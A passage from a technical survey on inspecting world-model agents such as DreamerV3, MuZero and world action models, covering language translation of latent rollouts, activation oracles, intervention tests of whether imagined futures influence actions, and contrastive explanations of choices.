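\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert p_i - q_i \rvert
$$

Suppose a teleporter sends the agent north or east with equal probability, and the agent goes north in 18 of the 30 translations and east in the other 12. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the distance is $\tfrac12(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.10$.

Even a perfect model and translator could easily produce that result. With only 30 samples, they would average a distance of about 0.07, and would reach 0.10 or more about 36% of the time. Barker and Leonetti describe the translations as "somewhat accurately" capturing the true randomness and leave open whether the remaining distance comes from the model or the translator, but part of it must come from the small sample size.

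A low distance also doesn't show that individual sentences are correct. If the translator always swapped "north" and "east", the distance in this example would be the same. The variety could also come from the translator, if it samples its words instead of taking the most likely ones. Translating one fixed rollout 30 times would show whether it does, because any variety in those sentences would have to come from the translator.

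### What the narrator never mentions

Somniloquy's narrator can report only what its vocabulary covers. In the room with the red key, it reported only which objects the agent went to and whether the agent moved. If such an agent knocked over a vase on the way, the narrator could not mention it, even if the world model had predicted it perfectly. The narrator also has to output something for every rollout, so it would probably describe an unfamiliar event with the closest sentence it can produce.

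An inspector should read the narrator's rules before any translations. If the rules don't cover lava, a translation that leaves out lava is no evidence that the path is safe.

### Tuning a language model on a frozen Dreamer

A pretrained language model already has a large vocabulary. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) connected one, the 11-billion-parameter vision-language model Llama 3.2, to a DreamerV3 world model trained on recordings of a real robot arm. They froze the world model and replaced Llama's image encoder with a single linear layer that takes latent states. They then tuned that layer and a small set of added weights on handwritten descriptions, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".

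The world model predicts 64 steps from the current frame and a proposed series of actions, and the language model receives every fourth state. Wu and colleagues judged whether each description matched what the robot really did when it grasped a cup or a bag of crisps:

| What the language model received | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent states | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Latent states encoded from the real future frames | 92% | 77% | 85% |
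| Current frames and planned actions, no world model | 37% | 36% | 37% |
| Decoded predictions, described by GPT-4o | 36% | 33% | 35% |
| Real future frames, described by GPT-4o | 61% | 43% | 52% |

The model in the third row is a useful baseline because it learned from the same descriptions but had to predict the outcome itself. Its score of 37% suggests that most of the correct descriptions depended on the world model's predictions. The GPT-4o rows are less informative, since Wu and colleagues didn't tune GPT-4o for the task and newer models may well describe such images better.

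Comparing the first two rows helps separate the model's errors from the translator's, which Barker and Leonetti could not do. Replacing predicted states with encoded ones raised accuracy by only 3 points. With encoded states, 15% of descriptions were still wrong, and those errors came from the encoder or the translator because nothing had to be predicted. The same check would work for Somniloquy. After the agent executes a plan, the inspector can encode the real frames and translate those states too. If that translation is correct and the plan's translation is wrong, the prediction is the likely cause.

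Wu and colleagues trained their translator on predicted states paired with descriptions of what actually happened. Like a decoder trained on predicted states, it can learn to correct the world model's consistent errors, writing "grasps the handle" when the predicted gripper stops just short of it. This helps Wu and colleagues, who want to know what the robot will do, but it could make a world model look more accurate than it is. Somniloquy avoids learning these corrections by training on encoded states.

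The translator may have learned to compensate for the world model's errors. In a separate analysis of 20 trials per task, Wu and colleagues rated the world model correct in 78% of cases and named its imprecise predictions as the main cause of failure. If so, real frames should have helped by more than 3 points, unless the translator had learned to compensate. The samples are small enough that chance could also explain the result.

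They also tested ways to score descriptions by collecting 16 for each of three outcomes (a grasp by the handle, a grasp by the rim and a failed grasp) and comparing them in pairs. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, could cleanly separate pairs about the same outcome from pairs about different ones, but ROUGE-L, which like BLEU-4 measures overlapping words, could not. As in the lava problem, the sentences differ only in the few words that matter.

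Unlike Somniloquy's ordinary translations, these descriptions can also change what the robot does. A separate policy proposes actions, which the system groups into six candidate plans. The language model describes the predicted outcome of each plan, then reads these descriptions and picks a plan. With the cup, success rose from 30% to 80%. When the instructions warned that the handle was covered in oil, the system still succeeded in 80% of trials, while a classifier that judged the latent states directly fell from 80% to zero.

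### Translation and explanation

Barker and Leonetti distinguish translating a plan, which covers what the agent will do and what will result, from explaining it, which covers why. For example, "The agent will take the long corridor" may translate a plan perfectly without explaining why the agent avoids the short one.

Researchers attempted the second task first. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, recorded 12 people thinking aloud while they played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They turned the recordings into a grammar that generates sentences for each situation, then trained a network to produce a suitable sentence from the game state, the action and the next state. The network's sentences matched the correct grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases on three maps, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule.

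Ehsan and colleagues state that such a rationalisation need not reflect how the agent made its decision. The network's input contains nothing about the decision process, so two agents that make the same move in the same position get the same rationale, even if one planned ten steps ahead and the other moved at random.

In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues later trained two generators on more than 2,000 reasons that 60 players gave aloud for their moves. One generator received the whole board, and the other received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog. A simple learning agent needed only that area to play well. When asked which rationales gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 people chose the whole-board ones and 15 chose the local ones. People may therefore prefer reasons that cite parts of the board the agent never used, but the experiment couldn't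 test this directly because the moves came from human players.

Somniloquy's sentences depend on the agent's own predicted states, so two agents that expect different outcomes can get different descriptions of the same actions. This ties the text more closely to the network than a rationale does, but only where the text describes what the agent expects.

### What activation oracles offer

Researchers have gone further with language models as the object of study. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer free questions about another language model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder words, and at each one the researchers add an activation $v$ to the oracle's own hidden state $h$, scaled to the same length:

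$$
h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}
$$

The oracle's training data consisted of about a million examples: questions about the instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then tested the oracle on models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. It named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting the model's internals. The word did not appear in the prompts, so the oracle could not have copied it from them.

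Two parts of this recipe don't transfer to a Dreamer agent. First, adding an activation directly works because both networks began as the same model and represent things in similar ways. A language model can't interpret a Dreamer state without a trained layer between them, like the one Wu and colleagues used. Second, the training answers come largely from text given to the model under study. A Dreamer agent receives no text, so someone still has to supply a narrator or write descriptions by hand. A narrator with access to the simulator could also generate questions, such as "Is there lava behind the agent?", along with their answers.

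The known failures of oracles transfer more easily. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details, vague answers and "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that. A translator for a world model could take a similar shortcut by recognising a kitchen and describing what usually happens there. To test for this, an inspector can train a second translator on only the first latent state and the planned actions. Only what the full translator gets right and the second doesn't is evidence about the later predicted states.

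The inspector should test translations separately for vagueness, because a sentence like "the agent moves and interacts with objects" is true of almost any rollout. The inspector can compare each translation with the narrator's descriptions of other episodes. If it matches those nearly as well as it matches the description of its own episode, it contains little information specific to the plan it translates.

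Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question repeatedly to catch invented details. On the secret-word task, an oracle's single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. With a world model, all ten translations have to come from one fixed rollout, because different rollouts may differ for good reason. Even then, agreement can't expose an error that the translator makes every time.

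A translator may also leave out information in the latent states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. If a probe recovers the lava from the predicted states but no translation mentions it, the translator has left it out, and the inspector should rely on the probe.

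## Checking whether the imagined future influenced the action

A decoded video or a translation can correctly describe the future an agent predicted even if that prediction had no effect on what the agent did. *GreenWAM* (2026), which describes a robot model that generates video and actions together, includes an episode in which the robot leaves a set of blocks in the wrong order. The frames the model generated beforehand showed the same wrong order, but the robot carried out the actions anyway.

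### Three roles of a rollout

Planners such as PlaNet, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel use rollouts to choose actions, and an inspector can log every candidate action sequence with its score. The rollouts can still have little influence on the chosen action. With TD-MPC2, for example, the inspector should check how often the planner's action differs from the one the policy prior would have produced alone.

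DreamerV3 uses imagined rollouts only in training, so a rollout rendered from a deployed agent is a forecast made for the inspector. The forecast may predict the agent's behaviour well, because the same actor chooses the imagined actions, but the agent would have acted the same way without it.

World action models are harder to classify. Many of them generate a future $v$ from the observation $o$ and the instruction $l$, and then generate the action $a$ from all three:

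$$
p(a \mid o, l) = \int p(v \mid o, l)\; p(a \mid o, l, v)\; dv
$$

The imagined future $v$ influences the action $a$ only if $p(a \mid o, l, v)$ changes with $v$. A network that has learned to take everything it needs from $o$ will output the same action regardless of $v$.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Is the Future Compatible?* that in many tasks, the generated video and the generated action matched better in successful attempts than in failed ones. But the two could match even if the video didn't influence the action, because a network could derive each separately from the same observation.

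### Removing or replacing the future

An inspector can test for influence by changing the future and measuring what happens to the action and to the success rate.

| Change | Sign that the action depends on the future | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action network's access to the future | The action changes and success falls | The network never ran without this input in training |
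| Replace the future with noise | The action changes and success falls | If nothing changes, training may have made the network tolerant of noise |
| Insert the future from another episode | The action shifts toward one that suits the other episode | A future that contradicts the observation may disrupt any action |
| Keep the future fixed while the observation changes | The action changes less than when both change | The old future may be impossible from the new observation |

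Most world action models start from random noise when they generate an action, so their actions vary even when nothing else does. One way to allow for this is to divide the effect of a new future $v'$ by the effect of new action noise $\varepsilon'$:

$$
D = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a(v', \varepsilon) - a(v, \varepsilon) \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a(v, \varepsilon') - a(v, \varepsilon) \rVert}
$$

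If $D$ is well below 1, changing the imagined future affects the action less than resampling the noise does. The inspector should also measure task success, since a tiny shift in the action can make a gripper miss a handle, while a large one may be harmless in open space.

*EWAM* (2026) ran a version of the third test. A robot model's internal representation of the future was saved from a successful attempt at a task, then inserted into the model's middle layers during the first three decisions of other attempts at the same task. The success rate fell in all five tasks. Because the inserted futures were realistic, this is better evidence than a test with noise, although some of the fall may be due to their conflict with the observation. The evidence would be stronger still if the arm reached for the place where the object had been in the saved attempt.

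*From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (2026) describes a robot model whose action module infers the movement between the current frame and an imagined one. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the imagined frame with a copy of the current frame or a noisy version of it. The design makes this result expected, because two identical frames imply no movement.

*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports a negative result for a model whose action network takes features from a video network as input. The experimenters identified the information about the future that the action and the robot's present state could not account for, and erased it from those features. The actions changed about as much as they did after erasing random directions. As with single-variable edits, information that a probe could read had little effect on the action. The method erases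 only linearly encoded information, so nonlinearly encoded information might have remained.

No published study of a world action model appears, as of October 2026, to have held the future fixed while changing the observation.

### Fast-WAM

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a world action model needs to imagine the future at run time, or whether learning to predict video in training is enough. Their model, Fast-WAM, combines a pretrained video generator with a smaller action network. In training it learns to generate both future frames and actions, but an attention mask stops the action network from reading the future frames. At run time the model drops those frames, and the action network works from features that the video network computes in a single pass over the current frame.

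The Fast-WAM paper compares its model with three variants built on the same video generator. The joint variant generates video and actions together, so each can influence the other. The video-first variant generates the video and then derives the actions from it. The last variant keeps Fast-WAM's design but is trained without video prediction. The table gives success rates on two sets of simulated robot tasks, RoboTwin and LIBERO.

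| Model | Learns to predict video | Imagines at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint variant | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video-first variant | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing imagination at run time changed scores by at most about one point, while removing video prediction from training lowered them by 4 to 8 points. On a real robot that folds towels, the variant without video training succeeded in only 10% of attempts, far below the others. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the video-first variant. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly through the representations it produces during training, rather than the futures a model generates when it acts.

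Fast-WAM's video network could still generate a future for an inspector to watch, but the mask would prevent the action network from using it. Like a rendered DreamerV3 rollout, the video would therefore play no part in choosing the action.

The results are less informative about models that do imagine futures. Each variant was trained separately, so the table shows that a policy can learn to act without imagined futures, but not that the joint variant ignores the ones it generates. Results for single tasks suggest that it doesn't. When pressing a stapler, Fast-WAM succeeded in 90% of trials in clean scenes and 97% in randomised ones, while both imagining variants succeeded in 50% to 57%. When moving a can to a pot, the imagining variants succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials, compared with 88% to 90% for Fast-WAM. These differences largely cancel out in the averages. Some of them could come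 from chance variation between training runs. A replacement test within a single trained model would avoid that problem.

### New scenes and new tasks

Both benchmarks in the Fast-WAM study test tasks on which the robot has trained. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison with Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings, then made the tests harder:

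| Test | Action network reads the future | Future removed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Altered cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, with video but no recorded actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The near tie on familiar tasks disappeared in the harder tests. The 64-point gap in the last row is partly due to the test's design. The extra videos trained only the video network, and a model whose actions can't depend on the predicted future has little access to what that network learned. The result is still strong evidence that predicted futures can guide actions, because the action network had never trained on those tasks.

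Zhou and colleagues then varied how much of the future one trained model generated. Normally the video network starts from pure noise and removes it over ten steps. The researchers stopped it after the first step and had the action network use the features from that step throughout. On one group of LIBERO tasks, success was 8 to 90 points higher than for the model with no future. Running the other nine steps raised success by at most 1.8 points in any test, and lowered it by at least 1.6 points under altered conditions.

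They conclude that the benefit comes from preparing the future, not from generating it. The training loss suggests what the first step may already contain. The video network learns to output the noise $\epsilon$ minus the true future $y$, under a squared-error loss. When its input is pure noise, it can read $\epsilon$ directly but has no trace of $y$, so its best output is

$$
u^* = \epsilon - \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \mid o, l\,\big].
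$$

To compute this, the network has to estimate the average future, so its first step can amount to a rough forecast. The action network reads internal features rather than this output, and nobody has tested whether those features contain the average. But if the first step is enough, the sharp details that later steps add to the video had little effect on the action, and explaining a movement by pointing to one of them is probably wrong.

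Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, also found that access to the future helped by about 15 points under altered conditions but hurt by 2 to 4 points on familiar tasks. They then changed the generated future inside two trained models. Mixing it with noise in equal parts changed the actions by less than 1% and made no substantial difference to success. Swapping its two time slots changed the actions by about 2% on familiar tasks and lowered success by 6 to 11 points. Under altered conditions, the same swap changed the actions by 13% to 14% and lowered success by 24 to 32 points.

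Tang and colleagues infer that policies rely more on the temporal order of the future than on its exact content. The swap shows that the generated future affects the action. The contrast with noise is harder to interpret, because models of this kind train on partly noised futures but never on reversed ones. Neither intervention tests a clean future with the cup in the wrong place, which might affect the actions just as much.

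*Utility-WAM* (2026) defines the effect of an imagined future as the difference between the actions generated with and without it, and reports cases in which the future makes the action worse. The system learns to predict when imagining a future will help and skips it otherwise, which cuts video generation by up to 75.5%. Its training signal is error against recorded actions rather than task success.

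### Choosing among several imagined futures

A world action model can also plan by generating several pairs of actions and futures, then carrying out the actions paired with the most promising future. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could help Cosmos Policy, a two-billion-parameter model, on simulated kitchen tasks. They sampled 16 candidates at each of 48 decision points. For each candidate, they restored the simulator to the same state, carried out the candidate's actions and let the policy finish the episode.

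Picking candidates at random succeeded 68.9% of the time. An oracle that picked a successful candidate whenever there was one succeeded 79.2% of the time. Picking by any of three scores computed from the imagined futures did no better than random choice. The model's own value estimate and a vision-language model's judgement of progress both gave 66.7%, and similarity to the current image gave 68.8%. At 42 of the 48 decision points, the 16 candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so no score could have helped. In a second test with 64 decision points and longer action sequences, random choice gave 50.2%, the value estimate 51.6% and the oracle 59.4%.

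Yuan, Yuan and colleagues treat the oracle's advantage as an upper bound on what a selector could gain, and leave open whether the predictions lack the necessary information or the scores fail to use it. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bound is much too high. Suppose two candidates each lead to success 70% of the time, depending on chance events later in the episode. If each runs once, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$. The oracle appears to gain 21 percentage points, even though the candidates are equally good.

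Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with several continuations per candidate. The single-run oracle gained 10.2 points. A selector that chose using three real outcomes per candidate, and was then scored on a fresh continuation, gained only 0.9. The value estimate gained 0.6, so its large shortfall against the oracle is weak evidence about the imagined futures. However, three outcomes give a noisy estimate. In tests with 17 continuations on another benchmark, the estimated achievable share of the oracle's gain ranged from 24% to 66% across three models.

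Choosing among the candidates could make little difference because they were nearly identical. After 16 steps, the robot's hand was typically within 0.15 to 0.35 centimetres of the same place. When Gao and colleagues instead shifted the planned movement by up to about 10 centimetres, the candidates differed meaningfully. A linear probe on the imagined futures then ranked them about as well as a probe on the real futures, but the model's value estimate used almost none of this information.

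A selector built from these findings keeps the policy's own action unless a probe on the imagined future predicts failure. In that case, it imagines twelve shifted versions of that action and picks the best. Success rose from 76.9% to 81.6% on training tasks and from 62.6% to 69.8% on unseen ones.

Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *World-Coherent Decoding*, also improved a fixed model by selection. Their method gives each candidate $n$ a combined score,

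$$
c_n = \lambda\,\tilde s^{\,\text{video}}_n + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde s^{\,\text{action}}_n ,
$$

and carries out the candidate with the lowest. The video term measures how improbable the imagined future is under the model itself. The action term measures how much the action changed direction and size while the model was generating it. After acting, the system compares the chosen future with the real observation. If the error is twice its past average, $\lambda$ falls to half its base value, so the imagined video counts for less in the next choice. The errors also train a small network that predicts, for later candidates, which futures will turn out wrong.

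On randomised RoboTwin scenes, success rose from 55.8% to 60.9%, with a gain of 16.4 points on Horizon-3, a group of longer tasks. The imagined futures may not account for all of the improvement, since the action term doesn't use them.

### Stopping when the prediction fails

A predicted future can affect behaviour without helping to choose the first action. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plans up to 64 actions, predicts video to match, and checks the plan as it moves. A small network receives the predicted frames, the latest real frame, the remaining actions and the instruction, and estimates whether the rest of the plan will still work. If the network's confidence drops below 0.5, the robot plans again.

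On randomised RoboTwin tasks, this system succeeded 88.2% of the time and needed 69% fewer planning calls than the original model, which replans every 16 actions and succeeded 85.7% of the time. The same retrained model reached 87.4% when it always carried out all 64 actions, so most of the gain in success came from changes other than the check. The check helped more on a physical robot, where average success over six tasks was about 13 percentage points higher than with fixed 64-action plans.

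A rule that replanned whenever the predicted and real latent states differed too much did worse than the trained checker. It reached 85.4%, below the model that never checked, presumably because many deviations don't affect the task. The trained checker receives much more than the predicted frames, so an inspector would have to replace only those frames to find out how much it relies on them.

### Differences in design that could explain the disagreement

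These results conflict less than they seem to, because "without imagination" means different things. Fast-WAM removes the future tokens and trains the action network to predict actions without them. A model stopped after one step of video generation has no watchable video either, but its actions still depend on a representation of the future.

The order of generation may also matter. World-Coherent Decoding works with a model that generates the future first and derives the action from it, so picking another future can directly change the action. Cosmos Policy generates the two together, and its candidates also vary less. In a side comparison by Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, the variation among actions sampled at one decision was 1.6% of the overall variation for Cosmos Policy and 4.9% for LingBot-VA, which also generates the future first. This is only suggestive because they used different benchmarks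 for the two models.

Training data could explain more of the disagreement. Zhang, Ito and colleagues got their gain after deliberately limiting the model's training on randomised scenes, which left more bad futures to avoid. Fast-WAM's evaluation on RoboTwin used 25,000 randomised demonstrations, and the success rate was already above 90%.

An average over a whole task can hide changes in how much the imagined future influences the action. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) blocked the action network's access to the future in a real robot model. A larger share of failures then occurred while the robot was searching for or approaching an object, whereas failures with access were more concentrated in stages that involve contact. When they disturbed different parts of the future, the approach stages were more sensitive to the middle and distant parts, while grasping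 and placing were more sensitive to the near part. Their robot model ProWAM therefore adjusts how strongly the action network attends to each part as the task progresses. An inspector should run replacement tests separately for each stage, because a future that guided the arm toward a cup may have had no effect on how the fingers closed around it.

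## Recovering the reason for a choice

A decoded rollout may show a robot carrying a cup of coffee down a corridor and delivering it, but this is only a forecast. To explain why the agent chose the corridor, an inspector also has to identify an outcome the agent values and an alternative it ranked lower. If a shorter route was open, a good explanation includes what made that route look worse.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, call the chosen behaviour the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". They simulate both in a transition model and can report the consequences that appear in one simulation but not the other. An inspector can make the same comparison with imagined rollouts.

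### Rolling out the rivals

1. Take the latent state at the moment of choice, and list the chosen plan and the rivals worth asking about.
2. Roll out each plan many times from that state, with no new observations.
3. Decode the rollouts, and read the predicted reward and value at every step.
4. Compute a running total for each rollout and find the step where the totals part.
5. Look at the decoded frames for that step, then check whether the ranking would reverse without the event they show.

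The running total after $k$ steps is

$$
G_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \gamma^{j}\, \hat r_j + \gamma^{k}\, \hat v_k ,
$$

where $\hat r_j$ is the predicted reward at step $j$ and $\hat v_k$ is the critic's estimate of what is still to come. If the critic is accurate, $G_k$ stays level until the rollout settles something uncertain. A jump therefore marks the frames to look at.

Forcing only the first action of a rival plan is often not enough. The actor may turn round at the next step, and then the inspector is comparing a plan with a delayed version of itself. van der Waa and colleagues handle this by adding a bonus $Q_I$ for the actions in the user's question to the agent's own action values $Q_t$:

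$$
Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)
$$

The bonus fades with distance from the present state, so the simulated agent follows the rival plan at first and then acts as it normally would.

TD-MPC2's planner computes a total for every candidate plan, so an inspector can log these totals. DreamerV3 acts without rollouts, so the inspector has to reconstruct the totals, and should at least check that the actor gives a higher probability to the plan with the higher total.

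### A choice between two routes

Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and delivering the coffee pays 1. The short route delivers at step 5, but has a 30% chance of a spill at step 3 that forfeits the reward. The long route delivers at step 9, with a 2% chance of a spill, also at step 3. The expected totals are

$$
\text{short: } 0.70 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.54 \qquad\quad \text{long: } 0.98 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.62
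$$

and the agent takes the long route. With an accurate critic, the running totals look like this:

| Rollout | Steps 0 to 2 | Step 3 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, no spill (70% of rollouts) | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Short route, spill (30%) | 0.54 | 0 |
| Long route, no spill (98%) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Long route, spill (2%) | 0.62 | 0 |

The short route's totals split at step 3, where the decoded frames show the cup tipping over in some rollouts. Without any spills, the short route would be worth 0.77 and the long one 0.63, so the ranking would reverse. The predicted spill therefore explains why the agent chose the long route. The inspector can also calculate that the agent would prefer the short route if its chance of a spill were below about 20%.

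Comparing a single rollout of each route would usually mislead the inspector, because in seven pairs out of ten the short route's rollout has no spill and earns more than the long route's. An inspector who estimates the totals from sampled rewards needs about 90 rollouts of each route before the difference of 0.08 is twice its standard error.

These rollouts show what the agent predicts for the short route, but not what kind of scene would have made the agent take it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) add a reverse world model to DreamerV3. They train it on the same recordings in reverse order to predict the preceding state from a later state and the action between them. Given the rival action and its result, it generates a scene in which the agent would be expected to choose that action. In the coffee example, this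 might be the short route with a dry floor. The reverse model learns which scenes came before an action in the recordings, so the inspector should also give the generated scene to the actor and check whether it chooses the short route.

### Judging the choice in hindsight

Explaining why an agent made a choice is different from working out whether another choice would have turned out better in the same circumstances. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that two plausible rollouts may not be a valid comparison if hidden background factors differ between them. For example, if two rollouts follow different routes but the floor is wet in only one, the difference in outcome isn't due to the route alone.

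Using the same random draws for both rollouts doesn't solve this. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on recorded transitions can't determine what another action would have led to under the same hidden conditions, however much data it has. The recordings never contain both outcomes of one event. A model can also relabel its random draws separately for each action without changing any of its predictions, so the same draw may represent different floors under different actions.

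Suppose the robot took the long route and spilled the coffee. The short route would also have failed if every day that is bad for the long route is bad for the short one, but it would have worked if the two routes never fail on the same day. Both cases fit spill rates of 30% for the short route and 2% for the long one. The inspector can still explain the choice, because the explanation depends only on those rates, but can't tell from the rollouts whether the choice was unlucky or lucky.

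For some physical systems, the observed outcome supplies what is missing. The paper estimates the result of another action $a'$ by adding the predicted difference between the two actions to the outcome that really occurred:

$$
\hat z_{\text{other}} = z_{\text{observed}} + \big(\mu_{a'} - \mu_{a}\big)
$$

Here $\mu_{a}$ and $\mu_{a'}$ are the world model's average predictions for the action taken and for the alternative. If a hidden current pushed a boat ten metres east, the estimate for a different heading includes about the same push. On four simulators, the method raised the share of variance explained in the true alternative outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. It relies on the action and the disturbance acting as separate forces over a short time. It can fail at sudden contacts, so it would predict poorly whether a cup tips over.

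### What a value or a distance leaves out

If the inspector stops the rollouts after two steps, the spill never appears. The critic estimates 0.60 for the short route and 0.68 for the long one. The inspector can see which route the agent ranks higher but not why, because an estimate of 0.60 could equally come from a guaranteed delivery with a reward of 0.7. DreamerV3's critic likewise reduces everything beyond the model's 16-step horizon to a single estimate.

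*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that a value is not, in general, enough to recover the expected future. In the paper's example, the agent can take either of two branches, each with a best final reward of 2, so the value of the starting state is 2 whichever branch the agent follows.

Their remedy is to learn a "belief map" $H$ during training. For each state and action, the map records how often the agent expects to visit every other state-action pair, discounted by how far off the visits are. They update it alongside the action values $Q$, so that for agents that store values in a table, with both starting at zero,

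$$
Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a'),
$$

where $R$ is the reward. For the short route, the map would contain 0.54 for the delivery and $0.3 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.26$ for the spill, so the spill would be visible even though the agent receives no reward or penalty for it. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, though the method can still work there.

A belief map can also reveal an agent's mistaken expectations. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. Simulating the real game would have given the true odds instead of the mistaken ones that shaped the agent's values.

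*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys methods that split the reward into types, learn a separate value for each, and show which trade-off decided a choice. A robot with separate values for speed and cleanliness might rank the short route higher on speed and lower on cleanliness. The split also has to be part of training, and it explains only trade-offs between types that the designers named.

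In LeWorldModel, the preference is a distance between the predicted end state and a goal. A squared distance of 0.5 could come from a misplaced block or a misplaced arm. Probes on both states can help tell which, but they can't explain why the goal is worth reaching, because the person who supplied the goal image decided that. The distance covers only the end state, so if a cup spilled on the way but the last frame looked the same as after a clean delivery, the distance wouldn't penalize the spill.

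Two agents with different goals can imagine the same future. One robot may take the long route to deliver coffee, while another takes it to reach a charger next to the delivery point. Their decoded rollouts would match frame by frame. An inspector could tell the two apart by their predicted rewards if one robot's reward came at the handover and the other's at the charger. If both rewards came at the same step, the inspector would have to imagine situations that separate the goals, such as a delivery point with no charger.

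### Models that predict only reward and value

MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, is harder to decode because its latent states need not contain enough information to redraw the screen, or match the true state of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) train these states only to predict reward, value and the agent's own policy. MuZero still plans with them, by searching over a tree of imagined moves.

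The theory behind such models is value equivalence. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent if they yield the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies $\Pi$ and functions $\mathcal V$. A Bellman update computes the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state:

$$
(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb E_\pi\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big], \qquad \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal V
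$$

The tilde marks the learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models learned this way can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Under a weaker requirement, proper value equivalence, the model only has to give the right long-run value for every policy in the set.

At the start of the short route, a model could meet the weaker requirement without representing the spill. It could predict a guaranteed delivery worth 0.7, which has the same expected value as a 70% chance of a delivery worth 1. MuZero's transition model is deterministic, so it can't produce one rollout with a spill and another without, and has to merge the two outcomes in some way. An inspector might then find the right values and the right choice, but no predicted event that explains them.

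Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder on five games. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few imagined moves but blurry by 20 moves. The Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects, and in Breakout the ball was missing even from states encoded directly from real frames. That agent still averaged 359 points, compared with 383 for an agent without a decoder. An agent would struggle to score so well without information about the ball, so the state probably contained that information and the decoder failed to draw it.

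Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent, so these images don't show what an ordinary MuZero state contains. In the Atari games they also gave the decoder's loss a weight of 25, which pushes the network to keep visual detail in its states. Playing strength changed little overall, but agents can play equally well with different internal states.

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found in *Visualizing MuZero Models* that imagined and encoded states may also follow diverging paths through latent space for the same actions. A decoder or probe fitted to encoded states may therefore fail on the states imagined during search.

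The reward and value predictions are least reliable for the alternatives that a contrastive explanation needs. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, compared predicted and true rewards for every short action sequence in three environments. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. It also grew with rollout length, even for the agent's own behaviour, so MuZero doesn't fully achieve value equivalence.

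A wrong prediction can still be the true reason for a choice. If a planner rejected the short route because its model overestimated the risk of a spill, the overestimate explains the rejection. It is less safe to explain DreamerV3's choices by its current model's predictions, because its actor learned from rollouts by earlier versions of the model. Those versions may have made different predictions about a route that the agent now rarely takes.

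In MuZero, a rival can also lose without a proper hearing. At each point in the search, the agent explores the action with the highest

$$
Q(z,a) + c\;\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)},
$$

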